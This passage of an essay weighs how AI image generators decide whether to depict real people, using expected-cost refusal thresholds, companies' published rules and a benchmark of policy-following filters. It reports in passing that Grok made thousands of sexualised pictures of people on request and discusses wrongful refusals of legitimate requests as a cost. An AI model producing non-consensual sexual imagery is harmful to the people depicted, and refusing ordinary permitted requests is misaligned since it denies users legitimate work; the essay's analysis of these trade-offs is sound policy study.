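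Meta left the video up and restricted it to adults. Under its *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, Meta removes a private intimate image only if something indicates a lack of consent, such as a vengeful caption, a police record or a report from the person shown. The woman had not reported the video, so Meta said it had no indication that she was real. Meta gives little weight to reports from friends because it cannot verify them, and false reports could lead it to remove pictures of consenting adults.

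The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended treating AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign that the person did not consent. This is the better default for sexual pictures, but it works only if the company knows that a video is AI-generated and shows a real person. A company that runs an image generator is better placed than Instagram was, because it knows that its own system made the picture and often has the photograph the user uploaded.

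### A threshold for refusing

A company that cannot tell which requests are wrongful can still compare how bad its two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the chance that a request of a certain kind is wrongful, *W* how bad it is to make a wrongful picture, and *R* how bad it is to refuse a legitimate request.

1. If the company grants the request, the expected cost is *p* × *W*.
2. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*.
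3. Refusing is better when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*.
4. This is true whenever *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *W*).

Suppose a wrongful picture does 99 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. The threshold for refusing is then a 1% chance of abuse. If 20 of 1,000 requests are abusive, granting them all does 20 × 99 = 1,980 units of harm and refusing them all does 980, so the company should refuse. If only 5 are abusive, granting them all does 495 units of harm and refusing them all does 995, so it should grant them.

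The company can often do better by sorting the requests more finely. Suppose it can use the wording of the prompts to pick out 100 of the 1,000 requests, including 18 of the 20 abusive ones. If it refuses those 100 and grants the rest, the total loss is 280: 82 from the legitimate requests it refuses and 198 from the two abusive ones it grants. Refusing everyone would give a loss of 980.

The numbers in the formula depend on the account of harm. For sexual pictures of acquaintances, a harm theorist might estimate what percentage of users will share them, perhaps 2%. A control theorist would estimate what percentage of the people shown have not consented, perhaps 90%. At 90%, refusing is right even if a wrongful picture is only slightly more than a ninth as bad as a wrongful refusal. But most people in birthday pictures have not consented either, so a control theorist who wants to allow those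 pictures has to say that they wrong people only slightly or not at all.

The threshold also depends on whether abusers can use other image generators. If nine in ten of the abusers a company refuses get the same picture elsewhere, refusing prevents only a tenth of the harm. *W* falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%, so the company would grant the requests even if 20 in 1,000 were abusive. By this reasoning, the least careful company would set the standard for all the others. The complicity argument avoids this because it gives a company a reason to count the full harm of any wrongful picture it makes itself.

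Nobody knows the values of *p* and *W*. Complaints are a poor guide to *p*, since people do not complain about pictures they never discover. The formula is still useful when the plausible estimates of *p* are all well above or well below the threshold. A company that thinks between 3% and 10% of requests are abusive does not need a better estimate if its threshold is 1%.

Meta makes a similar trade-off when it moderates posts. It removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage material, according to its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy. This default also stops consenting adults from posting such images.

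### Rights under risk

The threshold allows many small losses to outweigh a large one. With *W* at 99, a hundred users who each miss out on a joke count for more than one woman whose colleagues share a fake nude of her. Raising *W* to 9,999 only raises the number of users needed to 10,000. Rights theorists object to adding up the losses at all, because none of those users suffers anything close to what she does and nobody experiences their combined disappointment.

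A defender of the threshold can reply that each request usually involves one user and one subject. If 20 in 1,000 requests are abusive, the subject faces a 2% chance of losing 99, while the user faces a 98% chance of losing 1. The subject has more at stake, so the company should refuse, and it can reach that answer without adding up different people's losses.

This reply is less comforting when only 5 in 1,000 requests are abusive. The user then has more at stake, so the company grants the requests, knowing that about five in every thousand will result in someone suffering the full wrong. Each of those people can object that having faced only a small risk does not console them now.

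A company cannot refuse every request that has some chance of violating a right. A stalker could use an innocent birthday picture to convince people that he and his former girlfriend were still together. If no benefit could justify that risk, the company would have to refuse almost every picture of a person. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, read literally, come close to requiring this, because they forbid imagery of real people that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm".

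If people have a right only against risks above a certain level, such as one in 10,000, any particular level is hard to justify. A company that made billions of pictures, each carrying a risk just below it, would still harm many people.

A more promising test is whether each person could reasonably accept the policy in advance. People accept the risks of traffic partly because nearly everyone who might be hit by a car also benefits from roads. They could accept birthday pictures for a similar reason, since most people might enjoy making one and few will be harmed by one. But sexual pictures of acquaintances benefit the users who want them and endanger mostly women. The Oversight Board cites a 2023 report that found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99% targeted women.

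It also matters whether the picture itself would violate someone's rights or a user would have to misuse it first. Making a nude picture of someone who has not agreed to it wrongs them immediately, at least on Benn's view, while a birthday picture wrongs nobody until the stalker lies about it. People generally have a stricter duty not to commit a wrong than to prevent others from misusing what they make. A company can therefore insist on good evidence of consent before it makes a sexual picture, however many users that disappoints, and use the threshold for pictures that are innocent in themselves. It will still make some mistakes about consent, but it will not have counted users' enjoyment as a reason to risk them.

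### Responses short of refusal

The threshold is for a company that can only grant or refuse a request. Milder responses may prevent some of the harm while burdening honest users less than a refusal would. Suppose 1,000 users ask for realistic pictures of acquaintances in embarrassing but non-sexual scenes, and 20 of them mean to pass the pictures off as real. In this table, *W* is still 99 and *R* is still 1, and the figures for each response are invented to show how the comparison works.

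| Response | Harm prevented | Cost to each honest user | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the picture | 0% | 0 | 1,980 |
| Ask about consent | 30% | 0.05 | 1,435 |
| Add a label | 40% | 0.1 | 1,286 |
| Draw a cartoon instead | 80% | 0.3 | 690 |
| Refuse | 100% | 1 | 980 |

With these numbers, the cartoon is the best response because it prevents most of the harm and many honest users will be content with it. But for sexual pictures, if a cartoon prevented none of the harm, drawing one would result in a loss of 2,274, which is worse than making the requested picture. Honest users would get a worse result, and nobody would be safer.

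Asking about consent helps honest users who had not thought about it, and Ren's experiment suggests that current systems can ask. Asking does little to stop a liar, although a false statement gives the company clear grounds to close the account. A company that takes the user's word can add other safeguards. For example, Sora's videos made from uploaded photographs of people always carried a watermark when users shared them, according to SecurityBrief UK.

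A label works only if viewers see it. When the video of the woman in the tight dress appeared on Instagram, Meta was not yet detecting hidden records of origin in videos at scale, and relied on users to disclose their use of AI. The user who posted the video did not, so it had no label. OpenAI embeds such a record and an invisible watermark in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0. Investigators can use these to trace a picture, but ordinary viewers don't see them.

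The company can also leave out only the objectionable part of a request. If a user asks for a picture of an office party with one colleague topless, the system can draw the party with everyone dressed. This works when the nudity is incidental, but not when the purpose of the picture is to humiliate that colleague. The company should tell the user what it left out, so that an honest user can correct a misunderstanding. An explanation may also help an abuser reword the request, so it should give the reason without describing how the filter works.

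### What the companies forbid

The published rules of five large companies draw on all four accounts. OpenAI's current policies took effect on November 20, 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers many of its products. xAI now publishes its rules for Grok under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Meta has rules on sexual exploitation and harassment for what people post, and a separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* for people who use that model.

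| Company | What it forbids | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Control, but only where there is a risk of deception |
| OpenAI | Non-consensual intimate content | Control and dignity |
| OpenAI | Harassment, defamation, fraud and impersonation | Harm |
| OpenAI | Political campaigning and election interference | Harm, although the ban on campaigning also covers honest advertisements |
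| Google | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Control and dignity |
| Google | Using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent | Control |
| Google | Harassing, bullying or insulting others | Harm; for insults, offence or dignity |
| Google | Impersonating someone, living or dead, to deceive and without disclosure | Harm |
| SpaceXSI | Undressing real people or making pornographic likenesses | Dignity and control |
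| SpaceXSI | Deceptive impersonation and defamation | Harm |
| SpaceXSI | Showing someone in a false light | Control over how others see them |
| Meta | Sharing private intimate images where there are signs of missing consent | Control |
| Meta | Offering to make non-consensual intimate or kissing pictures | Control and dignity |
| Meta | Derogatory sexualised edits, even if the target has not complained | Dignity |
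| Meta | Impersonating someone without consent or legal right | Control |
| Midjourney | Pictures of real people that someone could use to harm | Harm |
| Midjourney | "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" | Offence |
| Midjourney | Pictures for political campaigns or to influence elections | Harm, by a very broad ban |

Midjourney applies its offence rule even to pictures that users make in private. The rule cannot be protecting viewers from a nuisance in those cases, so it rests on something like offence at the bare knowledge that a picture exists. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid much political caricature.

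OpenAI's rule on likeness has become more permissive, at least as written. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (OpenAI, July 2025) told users not to edit any picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this prohibited even brightening a photograph. The current wording would allow that and an obvious cartoon of a politician, but not a news-style photograph of a president's arrest.

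Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. This makes sense for a film about a deepfake scandal, but the wording doesn't exclude non-consensual intimate imagery, so on paper Google could weigh benefits against harms even there. Google's help page on enforcement, also called *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, leans further towards protecting people's control over their own image. It lists "using someone's image without their consent" among privacy violations and does not limit this to cases where the law requires consent.

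The dispute over Meta's Muse Image feature, which let users depict the owners of public Instagram accounts, shows how companies and their critics can rely on different theories of harm. Meta defended the feature by pointing to protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness. Meta did not notify people when someone made a picture of them, so they could not object to a particular picture.

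A written rule also does not show what a system will refuse. xAI's January 2025 rules prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, a year before Grok made thousands of sexualised pictures on request. A picture of someone in a bikini is arguably not pornographic, so those rules may not have covered it. The newer ban on undressing people does, but it will prevent such pictures only if the filters enforce it.

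### Three combined rules

A company that draws on several accounts must decide what to do when they conflict. It could consider only harm and apply the threshold to every request. It could put consent first and refuse to depict anyone who has not agreed, unless the public interest justifies the picture. Or it could set a dignity floor, which means never making a sexual or degrading picture of an identifiable person without good evidence that they agreed, and weigh harm in all other cases.

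| Request | Harm alone | Consent first | Dignity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in underwear, "only for me" | Refuse, unless a leak is very unlikely | Refuse | Refuse |
| Friend's advertisement, on the user's word | Make it | Ask the friend | Make it |
| News-style photograph of a president's arrest | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Labelled parody of a candidate promising to appoint a horse | Make it | Make it, as satire | Make it |
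| Colleague blowing out birthday candles | Make it | Refuse until the colleague agrees | Make it |
| Flattering shop advertisement using a stranger's holiday photograph | Possibly make it | Refuse | Possibly make it |

A rule that considers only harm lets a company grant the largest number of harmless requests, but the company must rely on estimates that nobody can check. Under this rule, better security would also make the underwear picture more acceptable, which is the same weakness that Öhman's secret image revealed.

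Putting consent first protects the stranger in the shop advertisement, whom the other rules may not protect. But nearly every request then depends on whether the person depicted has consented, which the system cannot check, so the company has to either refuse users who do have consent or accept false claims of it. A consent rule also needs a separate rule against deception, because a fake depiction of a president's arrest could mislead voters even if the president consented to it.

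A filter can observe most of the facts that the dignity floor uses, because the rule starts with what the picture shows. It needs evidence of consent only for the few pictures below the floor. Couples who want a nude portrait would have to verify themselves or go elsewhere, which is a real burden. The company would also have to judge which satire is degrading, and Hachfeld's pigs show how contentious that can be. The rule's main gap is the stranger's advertisement, which degrades nobody and may do little harm. A company could close the gap by also requiring consent for advertisements and endorsements, but it would then have to rely on the user's word more often.

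### Giving a filter a rule to follow

A company's filters have to apply whichever rule it chooses, rather than a general sense of what looks unsafe. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They wrote 28 policies for settings such as a family website and a medical reference service, and combined them with 265 images to make 2,000 test questions. For 262 of the images, the right answer was to allow the image under some policies and block it under others.

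Whether a filter should allow a picture of a recognisable celebrity depends on the purpose of the policy it applies. A "Parody Friendly" policy for personal art tools blocks only counterfeit products, so the filter should allow the picture. Under a "Stock Photo" policy for commercial images, the filter should block the same picture because an advertiser might use it without the celebrity's permission.

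Song and colleagues gave a model credit only when it answered correctly about the same image under two conflicting policies. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. A small model that the researchers trained on such pairs scored 72.1. All three companies have released newer models since, but the results show that a model can be good at spotting risky content and still follow a particular company's rule poorly.

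The researchers produced the correct answers in two steps. Three AI models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contained a celebrity's face, and the researchers used the majority answer. A fixed rule then turned those answers into a decision to allow or block. An image company could use the same method to find out whether a bad refusal came from misreading the picture or from a bad rule.

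The method works poorly when a judgment depends on facts that are not in the picture. None of the questions covers whether the person shown has consented. The definition separates a counterfeit from a parody by the maker's intent to deceive, but the models had to judge counterfeits only from what they could see.

Song and colleagues treat any fact that the models cannot settle as false. If a company added consent to the list and treated it the same way, the outcome would depend on how the question was worded. When nobody knows whether the subject consented, a rule that blocks a sexual picture unless "the subject agreed" is true would block it, while a rule that blocks it only if "the subject objected" is true would allow it. Meta's search for signs of missing consent works like the second rule, which is why the video of the woman who had closed her account stayed up.
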